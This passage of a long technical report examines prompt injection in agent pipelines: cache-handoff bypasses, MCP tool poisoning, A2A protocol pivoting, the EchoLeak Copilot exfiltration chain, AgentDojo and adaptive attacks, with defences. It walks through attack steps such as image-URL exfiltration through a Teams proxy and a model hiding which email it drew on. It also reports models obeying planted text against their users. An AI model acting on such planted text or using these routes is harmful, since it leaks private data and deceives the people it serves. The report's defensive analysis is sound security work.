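The part of a cache that comes from ordinary text is easier to recover. Yun and colleagues, for example, asked a receiver to restate a question it had only as a cache, to see how much had survived the conversion. Auditors and attackers can both use this kind of recovery. Fu and colleagues suggested that sending caches without text could improve privacy, but *LCGuard* (2026) points out that keys and values correspond closely enough to the input tokens for an attacker to reconstruct those tokens.

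### Attacks that text filters miss

An assistant's main model may be trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, but that training may not apply if a cheaper model reads a web page and returns its cache, because the main model never processes the page itself. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent-in-the-Middle* with a hardened 8-billion-parameter model. It followed 0.4% of the planted instructions when it read the text itself. When a 3-billion-parameter model read the text and passed on a converted cache, the hardened model followed about 30% with four standard converters and 44.2% with another.

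A filter could still scan the page before the cheaper model reads it, but not what that model passes on. Baser and colleagues found that cache handoffs also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. They propose a guard that corrects the converted cache on the receiving side. When an attacker controlled the sender, the guard brought the success rate of harmful requests to within 4.5 percentage points of the normal rate. An attacker who retrained the sender could still get past it, though with more difficulty.

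According to the survey, the field has settled on using text wherever people need to oversee the system and hidden states between agents. Brito and Baquero built a system of this kind and then attacked it. In their system, several specialists each hold part of the evidence, write a short visible statement, and send their full cache to a coordinator. The system answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 15 for a matching team that communicated in text, although a difference that size on so few questions could be partly luck.

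Because the visible statement doesn't constrain the cache, an attacker who controls a specialist can alter the cache and leave a plausible statement in place, so a checker that reads the statements finds nothing wrong. Simple alterations, such as random numbers or values eight times too large, brought accuracy close to zero, but a check on the size of the numbers could catch them. An attacker with access to the coordinator's weights could alter the cache while keeping its numbers in the normal range. This cut the correct answers from 21 to 5, and the size check rejected none of the altered caches.

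The proposed defense, borrowed from network security, has the sender use a secret key to compute a code from its identity, the session, the visible statement and a fingerprint of the cache. The receiver recomputes the code and checks that it matches. This check accepted all 774 legitimate caches and rejected all 295 that had been altered in transit. It doesn't protect against a compromised sender, which could attach a valid code to a malicious cache.

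### Text also leaves things out

Supporters of hidden-state messages can reply that text is less transparent than it looks. As Zhang and Emu note, a written message contains only the tokens the sender produced, not the alternatives it was weighing. A model's written steps can also omit the factors that determined its answer, and a short message can leave out a relation the next stage needs.

A text message is useful in a pipeline even when it doesn't explain the sender's reasoning, because it is a complete record of what the sender passed on. If the first model writes a message requesting a £380 refund, code can compare that figure with the £38 price without knowing why the model wrote it. If the figure is passed in a cache instead, the code has nothing to check until the second model writes its draft, and by then the figure may already have affected other choices.

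The reply is as good an argument for longer text messages as it is for caches. In the comparisons by Yun and colleagues, the receiver usually did better with the full text of the original prompt than with a converted cache. A builder whose pipeline loses information between stages can therefore try passing on more text first, and consider caches if rereading that text takes too long.

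## The Model Context Protocol: one interface for many tools

Models can pass a cache to each other only if a builder has prepared them for each other. Most of the industry has instead worked on shared text formats, so that any assistant can use any tool. The best-known format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

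Without a standard, each pairing of an assistant with a service needs its own connecting code. Ten assistants and twenty services could need 200 connectors, but with MCP they need 30 pieces of software, one for each assistant and one for each service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. This is not a count of users, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly. Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers.

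### One tool call from start to finish

An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The client is the part of the assistant's software that sends requests to servers. In the refund example, the wrapper around the model would contain a client, and a server would provide access to the order database. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the specification's page on tool calls, describes the exchange between client and server.

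The client begins by sending the request `tools/list`. The server answers with a definition of each tool, which for the order lookup might be:

```json
{"name": "look_up_order",
 "description": "Get the price, delivery date and courier note for an order",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"order_number": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["order_number"]}}
```

The input schema declares which arguments the tool takes and of what type. As with any tool call, the definition goes into the model's context, and the model writes down the tool's name and the argument. The client turns this into a message to the server:

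```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "look_up_order",
            "arguments": {"order_number": "4417"}}}
```

A real message also carries metadata, such as the protocol version. The server looks up the order and sends back the result, and the client adds the whole result, including the customer's courier note, to the context.

If order 4417 doesn't exist, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, and the client should show this to the model so it can try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

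The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the user the inputs before sending them. Both recommendations use the word "should", which in technical standards marks something as optional but advised, so an application can follow the protocol without doing either. Servers are required to validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs.

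### The revision of July 2026

The largest revision of MCP since its launch came out on 28 July 2026. Until then, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool. The server sent back a session identifier, which every later request had to include, and those requests had to reach the same running copy of the server. Each request now carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy can respond (Model Context Protocol project, 2026). The change mostly matters to companies that run servers for many users at once.

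The change that matters more for pipelines is that a server can no longer tie its state to a session. A shopping server's `create_basket` tool, for example, now returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes as an argument when it calls `add_item`. The Model Context Protocol project argued in its post on the release candidate that this is often better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle, reason about it and pass it to another step. Anyone reading the transcript can also see which basket each call refers to.

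The drawback is that the handle is now text in the model's context. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, an opinion piece by a developer of agent systems, warned that planted text in a support ticket or a tool's response could give an attacker a valid handle. The specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability", and advises but does not require servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. With this check, a stranger cannot use a stolen basket number. A server without logins can check only the handle itself, so it should make its handles hard to guess and let them expire. Kale also noted that the protocol requires no authentication by default, and cited a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026.

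Even a careful check on the caller leaves one gap. Planted text could cause the shop's assistant to swap one order's handle for another that the assistant is also allowed to use. The check would still pass because the caller is genuine and has permission, so this is another case of the confused deputy problem.

Several other changes bear on what people can see and control:

- **Tracing.** The specification now fixes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one program to the next. A developer can follow a request from the assistant through the client and the server to whatever the server calls, and see it all as one tree. Several tools already did this in their own ways. The trace records which call led to which, but it doesn't record whose text led the model to make the call.
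- **Questions to the user.** A server may ask for something, such as confirmation that it should delete three files, only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this.
- **Schemas.** A schema can now use the full JSON Schema language, including alternatives and conditions. The shop could require a delivery date only if the order's status is "delivered".
- **Authorization.** A client that deals with many servers can confuse one login service with another, and an attacker can exploit the confusion. Clients must now check a login service's stated identity before they use its response, and must never reuse credentials issued by one service with another.

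The authorization changes make it harder to steal an agent's credentials, but they don't stop an agent with legitimate credentials from acting on planted instructions. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells security products, concluded that the revision prevents session hijacking and stops servers from asking unprompted questions, but leaves developers responsible for the state that the protocol used to manage. That seems fair, although developers who relied on the old session identifier as proof of identity were already taking a risk.

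A server can state its identity in each result, but the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's official Python software kit warns that this identity is self-reported and unverified, suitable for display and logging but not for security decisions.

### What a schema can check

Structured output has two meanings here. A model provider can force a model to write in a declared format, for example by allowing only next tokens that keep the text valid. An MCP server can also declare an output schema for a tool. The server must then return data that fits the schema, and the client should check that it does. In both cases, the next program can rely on the form of what it receives, which removes the kind of formatting failure that stopped AgentVerse, the team of agents in the MASLab tests, from answering many of its mathematics problems.

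Suppose the order lookup declares a price, which must be a number, and two text fields for the delivery date and the courier note. It returns:

```json
{"price_paid": 38, "delivered": "2026-09-14",
 "courier_note": "Please leave it next door"}
```

The table shows what happens to this record after various changes.

| Change | Does it pass the schema? |
|---|---|
| The price becomes the words "full refund" | No, because it isn't a number |
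| The price becomes 380 | Yes |
| The order number belongs to another customer | Yes, if that order exists |
| The courier note becomes an instruction to the assistant | Yes, because it is text |

A schema checks only the form of the data, so an instruction in a text field passes. The requirement that servers sanitize their outputs doesn't solve this, because a program can't reliably tell an instruction to the assistant from an instruction to the courier when both are polite requests in English.

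Schemas can still reduce the risk if the builder makes the fields narrow. A numeric field can't hold a sentence, and if the courier note becomes a choice between "leave next door", "leave in the porch" and "ring the bell", the customer can't write anything in it. But the shop can't turn the customer's complaint into a menu without losing the details that justify a refund, so some field has to stay open. A schema also doesn't record who filled in a field, which systems that label their data do.

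A revised schema can refer to another schema at a web address, and a malicious server could use this to make the client fetch any address the server chooses. Clients therefore must not follow such references automatically. They should also limit how deeply a schema can be nested and how long they spend checking it.

### Composing tools in code

In the exchange above, everything a tool returns goes through the model. This wastes tokens when one tool's output is needed only as input to another. *Code execution with MCP*, a November 2025 post from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that downloads a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. The model reads the whole transcript as the result of one tool call, then writes it out again as an argument to the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. The model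 may also make mistakes while copying.

Tool definitions also take up space in the context window, so an agent with thousands of tools could have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reaches the user's request.

Anthropic proposes presenting each tool as a small code file in a folder. The agent looks through the folders, reads the files for the tools it needs and writes a short program that calls them. The program moves the transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce, and only what the program prints reaches the model. Similarly, an agent can filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet in code and read only five rows.

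A coding agent can do the same at a command line. For the refund, it could write:

`orders get 4417 | jq .price_paid | refunds draft 4417 --amount -`

`orders` and `refunds` stand for commands the shop might provide, `jq` picks one field out of JSON data, and the last hyphen makes `refunds` read the amount from the pipe. As in the Unix examples, the data moves between programs, so the model never copies the price.

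Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Code execution with MCP*, wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs did the same job more effectively. He found Anthropic's proposal interesting as a way to combine the two.

#### Cost

Token use in Anthropic's example fell from 150,000 to 2,000, a saving of 98.7%, but this was a favourable case in which the agent had many tools and needed only two. In a separate comparison by AIMultiple, code execution used 165,000 input tokens, 78.5% fewer than the 771,000 used by ordinary MCP calls. It used 2.2 times as many output tokens, because the model had to write the programs. Providers usually charge more for output, but both versions produced so little that the bill would still fall by about 73% if an output token cost five times as much as an input token.

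However, the builder has to run programs that a model has just written. Anthropic said this requires a secure environment isolated from other systems, resource limits, and monitoring. Direct tool calls need less of each. An agent with three tools and short results probably gains too little to justify these safeguards.

#### Inspectability

With direct calls, every intermediate result is in the transcript, though a person may have to search 50,000 tokens to find the relevant line. With code, the transcript contains a short program that shows exactly which field went where, and a person can read it in a minute and run it again. The data itself stays in the execution environment unless the program prints it or the environment logs it. If the refund command above drafted the wrong amount, the program would show that the amount came from the `price_paid` field, but not the field's value. The builder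 has to add a log to record that value, as `tee` would in a Unix pipe.

Code can also deliberately keep data from the model. Anthropic described a client that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them, then restores the real values when they go to another tool. Keeping data from the model also partly protects the agent, since text the model never reads can't instruct it. If someone at the meeting had read out an order to the assistant, the code would copy it into Salesforce as ordinary text, but the next model to open the record could still read it.

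The protection doesn't extend to the program the model writes. A model that has read the customer's email and accepted its claim about £380 can write 380 into the command instead of taking the price from the pipe. A program can also call many tools in one run, so a client that asks the user to approve each call may end up asking them to approve a whole program, which fewer users can judge. mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a short comment on Anthropic's post, suggested reviewing new tools written by an agent before anything runs them, then letting the agent use them freely within set limits.

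Another answer is to put the checks in the service itself, so that they apply however the agent reaches it. Google announced such a scheme in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that, from 1 February 2027, agents will have to reach Gmail, Drive and the other Workspace services through Google's MCP servers or its command-line program. Both check requests against the organization's permissions and require the user to confirm sensitive operations, such as sending an email or changing who can see a file. The command-line program returns structured JSON, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, so an agent can use it in pipes like the one above.

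### Tool poisoning

The table of trusted and untrusted text in the refund example lists tool descriptions as trusted because the shop's own developers wrote them. If the shop connects someone else's server, that server's author writes its tool descriptions, so they are no longer trusted text. The client puts them in the model's context before the user has asked for anything. An attacker can use a tool's description for prompt injection, which is called tool poisoning.

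In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it against an assistant connected to two MCP servers. One gave access to the user's WhatsApp messages and had no flaw. The other offered a "random fact of the day". SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how the attack unfolded:

1. The user connected the fact server, whose description was harmless at that point.
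2. The server later changed the description. The new text told the model how it should use the other server's tool for sending WhatsApp messages, including a different recipient.
3. When the user asked the assistant to send a message, the model followed the new text and called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's phone number and the user's chat history.

The fact server never accessed WhatsApp itself, and the model did not have to call the server's tool. The descriptions from all connected servers share one context, so reading the tool's description was enough to influence how the model used WhatsApp. The attacker used the assistant's permission to send messages.

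According to Unfold, the assistant did show a confirmation dialog, but the user had to scroll to see the changed recipient. SmarterArticles therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool. A dialog with the recipient's name in large letters at the top would have given the user a fair chance of noticing the change, though people who approve dozens of calls a day would still miss some.

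The specification only partly addresses this problem. It requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data, unless they trust the server. But this rule doesn't cover the tool's description, which a model must read to use the tool. A client could store the description the user first approved and ask for approval again if it changes, which would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration.

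Figures from Ox Security suggest how much this would help. The company examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported the results. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Among agent skills, which are folders of reusable instructions for agents, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. Ox reported that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw. A client that only watches for changes would miss these because it would have no clean version to compare them with.

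Ox sells security software, and these percentages are shares of the servers it had already flagged, so they don't show how common poisoning is among all MCP servers. They fit the expectation that attackers will put instructions where an agent reads them and code where a machine runs it. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can check which code is running. These two findings are probably more useful to someone deciding what to install.

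In April 2026, Ox had made a more contentious claim, that a flaw in MCP put up to 200,000 servers at risk. To start a server on the same machine, an MCP client runs a command from its configuration. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Ox found a research application that let users fill in this command. Whatever they typed ran on the application's server, even if no MCP server started. Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour, not a valid vulnerability, because a user has to approve the change to the configuration. Ox answered that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to discover the danger.

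Anthropic is right that the feature works as designed, since its purpose is to run commands. The fault arose when an application passed a stranger's text to it. But Ox has a point that the easiest fix is a safer default in one shared library, which would reach many applications whose developers never thought about the problem.

### Agent2Agent and protocol pivoting

MCP connects an agent to tools. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents could also give work to other agents, including ones built by other companies. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how A2A works. Each agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file that lists what it can do. Another agent reads the card and sends a task. The two can exchange messages during the task, and the agent doing it returns the finished output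 as an artifact.

An agent card has the same weakness as a tool description, because its author can write anything in it. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares attacks on the two. An attacker can impersonate a genuine tool by registering one with nearly the same name on a malicious server, or impersonate a genuine agent by publishing a card that imitates its card. An attacker can also extract information by designing a tool's parameters to collect extra data, or by writing the skills and examples on an agent's card to draw it out.

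Many companies use both MCP and A2A, and a request can cross from one protocol to the other. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, calls attacks on this crossing "protocol pivoting". *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes four steps. First, an instruction enters text that an agent reads. The agent then uses an MCP tool on an internal service. Next, it delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task as much as it trusts the first agent. Finally, the second agent interacts with an outside service in the first agent's name.

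Suppose the shop splits its assistant into a complaints agent, which reads emails, and a payments agent, which makes refunds and accepts tasks only from the shop's own agents. The customer can't send the payments agent anything directly, but her email can lead the complaints agent to delegate a task that asks for a refund of £380 on order 4417. The payments agent receives a well-formed request from an agent whose identity it has checked, and nothing in the task shows that the amount came from outside the shop. It therefore treats the request as trusted, although nobody decided that it should.

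The idea was circulating before Syed's first paper on it, the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), published in May. In March, *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argued that every system that bridges two agent protocols creates a "translation boundary" whose security nobody had examined.

#### What the reported cases support

In October 2026 the press reported that several large organizations had fixed flaws Syed had found. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. A French news report, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, leaves out the city and adds the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government. Both lists are based on Syed's own account.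 According to the French report, in each case an attacker could get one agent inside the company's network to pass malicious instructions to others.

They shared an old flaw, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach. Google's tool, which connects agents to databases, didn't check where redirects led, so a specially written parameter could make it follow one to an internal address. Google's flaw scored 8 out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.7 for Rapid7's. Google added lists of allowed and forbidden addresses, and the tool now refuses to start with an unsafe address.

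These details match Syed's second step, the use of an MCP tool on an internal service. The Google flaw needed no second protocol. The published fixes are therefore good evidence that MCP servers often trust their inputs too much, but weaker evidence that requests become more trusted as they pass from MCP to A2A. Syed's June draft is also partly out of date. It requires servers to refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete, but the July revision of MCP removed the handshake. The draft also claims that MCP has no binding security requirements, which is not true of the July specification.

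#### Whether it is a new kind of attack

Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, has also studied attacks on MCP and regards protocol pivoting as a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"). He is right about the cause, because the attack would fail if the complaints agent ignored the planted sentence. The attack also doesn't depend on having two protocols, since the payments agent would be fooled in the same way if both agents used A2A or shared a folder.

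The name still helps in deciding where to put defences. Training the complaints agent to resist planted text makes an attack less likely to succeed at the first step, but the payments agent will still accept requests as readily as before. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the sender is who it claims to be. The payments agent has to treat the task as though the customer had written it. This applies the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange to messages from other agents. In the shop's case, the payments agent could compare the amount with the price paid and refuse the £380, whichever agent had requested it.

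Google's November announcement includes a gateway that handles both MCP and A2A traffic. It verifies each agent's identity, applies the organization's access rules, blocks outgoing connections by default and screens requests for prompt injection. Blocking outgoing connections would stop an agent from contacting an outside service on a stranger's behalf, and the access rules could forbid the complaints agent from requesting payments. If the complaints agent is allowed to request refunds, though, its £380 refund request would probably pass the screening, because it contains an order number and an amount but not the email itself.

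## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email that could make an assistant leak data

The planted text in the refund and WhatsApp examples works because the assistant can act on it, by drafting a refund or sending a message. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that planted text can also be dangerous when the assistant only answers questions. In January 2025, they told Microsoft that a stranger could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to take private information out of a company just by emailing an employee. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and made it public on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

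Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organization's own material. It searches what the employee has access to, including email, files, shared sites and chat history, and puts relevant passages into a language model's context window beside the question. The model writes an answer from these passages. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't ask Copilot anything, but their emails can reach it through an employee's mailbox.

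### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account of the flaw by the team that found it. The attack passed through four interfaces, each with its own safeguard.

When the email arrived, it went through a classifier, a program that estimates whether a text contains a prompt injection and is meant to keep suspicious text away from the model. Aim's email contained instructions, but they were worded like ordinary office instructions to the recipient, and the classifier let them through. This defense depended on instructions to an assistant looking different from instructions to a person, and the shop's courier note has already shown that this difference can't be relied on.

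The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves passages related to the question, and the sender chooses what an email is about, so Aim could make its email a likely match for many everyday questions. The safeguard at this interface was access control, which limits retrieval to what the employee may read. It worked as designed, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the confidential files. But it was wrong to assume that any two texts one person may read are also safe to put in one context.

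When the model wrote its answer, it followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. A request to that address would deliver the data, because anyone who runs a web server can see the full address of each request. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from answers, but the filter was safe only if it read the text the same way as the chat window, which displayed some kinds of link that the filter didn't recognise. Copilot normally refers to the documents behind an answer, but the model obeyed an instruction in the email not to mention the email.

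In the simplest version of the attack, the employee had to click the link to send the data out. Aim then removed that step by having the model write the address as the location of an image, which a browser requests automatically when it displays the page. Microsoft had a safeguard for this too, a list of the sites from which the page could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The safeguard depended on requests to Microsoft sites ending there. Syed found the same kind of flaw in several MCP servers, and it makes the Teams service a confused deputy as well.

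None of the later safeguards had information showing that the address in the answer came from an outside email. The link filter received it as part of the model's output. With a record of the address's source, the system could have enforced a simple rule that text from outside the organization can't determine where the browser sends a request.

Reports call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context, but this is normal use of the product.

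### Severity, fix and known harm

In the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, Microsoft rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US standards institute NIST rates it 7.5 (high). The copy in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that both agree that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. They differ mainly on whether the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the faulty component into things that other parts of the system protect. Microsoft said it did, which seems right, since the sender had no permissions in the organization and reached its files using the employee's permissions.

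Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator could have prevented the attack by changing a setting. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that Microsoft has since begun to strip some links and images from outside email. It reportedly also lets organizations keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. That option blocks this route completely where it applies, but Copilot then can't answer questions about those messages.

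Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. An outsider can't easily check this, because a victim would have noticed at most an image that failed to load.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit. It was real-world in that it worked on a widely used product, but only the researchers are known to have run it. Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the disclosure that it was an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia in effect replies that those attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could steal only certain kinds of data. That difference matters because an employee can learn not to ask an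 assistant about strange web pages but can't stop strangers from sending email.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's name for the pattern behind these attacks is the "lethal trifecta". As he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an attacker can easily trick an agent into giving away data if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted text
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

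Copilot had the first two, since its purpose is to read private files and email. The third was much harder to see, because Copilot couldn't send email and its list of tools included nothing else that sends data out. Data could instead leave through the chat window, together with the employee's browser and the Teams service. Willison warns that such routes are almost limitless, and he includes loading an image or offering a link among them. The trifecta describes EchoLeak well, but a builder would have had to apply it to the whole pipeline, including the software that displays the answer, because no single component had all three. The model could read the files but had no internet connection, while the Teams service was connected but couldn't read the files.

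Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. People use Copilot because it can read their private data, and much of their work arrives as email from outside, so vendors usually block the route by which data could leave. Willison reports that this was the fix in most of the cases he has collected, which include flaws in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Slack. It keeps the product useful but does not stop the injection. An email could still lead Copilot to give the employee a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier.

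The trifecta also covers only data theft. The customer who plants a claim about £380 isn't trying to steal data, and her attack works even if the assistant can't contact anyone outside the shop. An assistant without the third element, outside communication, can still misuse its permissions.

Willison is most worried about people who connect tools themselves, because no vendor sees the whole combination. MCP makes connecting tools easy. GitHub's official MCP server alone had all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and expose that code by opening pull requests (proposed code changes). In the WhatsApp attack, the malicious text came from one server and the messages from another.

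### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Removing one of the three elements usually makes the assistant less useful, so builders often leave the pipeline as it is and try to make injection less likely to succeed. They can put a filter in front of the model to catch planted instructions, or train the model to ignore them. AgentDojo is a common test for both.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and a few goals an attacker might have. In the office, for example, a user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants to get the user's Facebook security code from the agent. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could realistically have put it, such as in an email the agent will read.

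The first version paired each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 tests. The set has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world afterwards, for instance whether the agent sent the email. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds (the attack success rate).

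All three numbers are necessary because an agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the attack had fooled them.

### Filters

A filter reads each document or tool result before the model does. It may look for phrases typical of injections or use a small model trained on examples of them. He, Wang and colleagues tested several filters on AgentDojo in *PIPETTE* (November 2026), a paper mainly about training. The table shows their results with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over five kinds of attack written in advance.

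| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% |

PromptGuard stopped every attack that directly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, but 31% of attacks disguised using the agent's own tools still succeeded. Familiar attacks are easy for a classifier to catch, and the EchoLeak email was written to avoid resembling them.

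Filters also hinder the user's task during an attack, because they discard the whole text they flag. If the shop's filter discarded the kettle email, it would keep the £380 out of the draft, but also the customer's genuine complaint about the crack. When there was no attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with PromptGuard or PIGuard than without them.

Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Engineers expect a defence against SQL injection to stop every attack, since an attacker who learns which 5% get through will use only those.

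### Attackers who adapt

All the attacks in that table existed before the defences were tested against them, but a real attacker can study a defence and keep trying until something works. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey used automatic search to improve the planted text, while most tests of defences still used attacks written by hand. They warn that testing this way produces a "false sense of security".

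In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers from the model itself. Each attack used the same basic loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next round. In some attacks, a program searched for better wordings with a language model's help. In others, a model learned to write attacks through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the systems by hand.

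The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but automatic search raised the rates above 95% for both defences. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

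Prompt sandwiching works the same way as re-grounding, which helps a stage that lacks information about the task. But one of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own, and an agent that believes this has no reason to act differently when it rereads the user's request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so a success rate above 90% doesn't mean that a stranger's first email would work nine times out of ten. They also tested each defence with the methods of its original paper, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. Their results do show that a rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of how a defence will do against someone who is trying to get around it.

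### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Training aims to produce a model that can read dangerous text safely, whereas a filter has to identify that text before the model reads it. The developer collects injections that work against the model, places them in the documents and tool results of practice tasks, and rewards the model for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker asked. The planted text stays in the context, so the model can still use the rest of the document. He and colleagues describe this as common practice in industry and cite Google's work on Gemini and OpenAI's on its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

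Getting a wide enough variety of attacks is difficult because developers usually train a second model to write them, and it tends to find one trick that works and repeat it in new words. He et al. compared two such attack generators. One broke the agent on 69% of the training tasks and the other on only 33%. But the agent was less safe after reinforcement learning on the stronger generator's attacks. The most effective new attack then succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on the weaker generator's attacks.

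The PIPETTE system keeps a list of the attack strategies found so far, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. It rewards the attack generator for successful attacks that the listed strategies don't explain, so rewording a known strategy brings almost no reward.

The agent then learns to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. It is also rewarded for finishing the task safely, but that alone can't show which part of a long run was wrong. PIPETTE therefore scores each token the agent writes, by comparing how likely the token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the planted text with how likely it would be if it had been told to obey:

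token score = log( P(token | told to ignore) / P(token | told to obey) )

Suppose the model is drafting the kettle refund. "38" is much more likely if someone has told the model to ignore the planted sentence, so "38" scores above zero and "380" scores below zero. Training then makes "38" more likely and "380" less likely.

He and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks and tested them on AgentDojo, with an attacker that could make up to about 250 attempts at each task and learn from the results. The table shows how often the more effective of two automatic search methods succeeded. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20B to rank instructions by their source.

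| Model | Without further training | With an earlier training method | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

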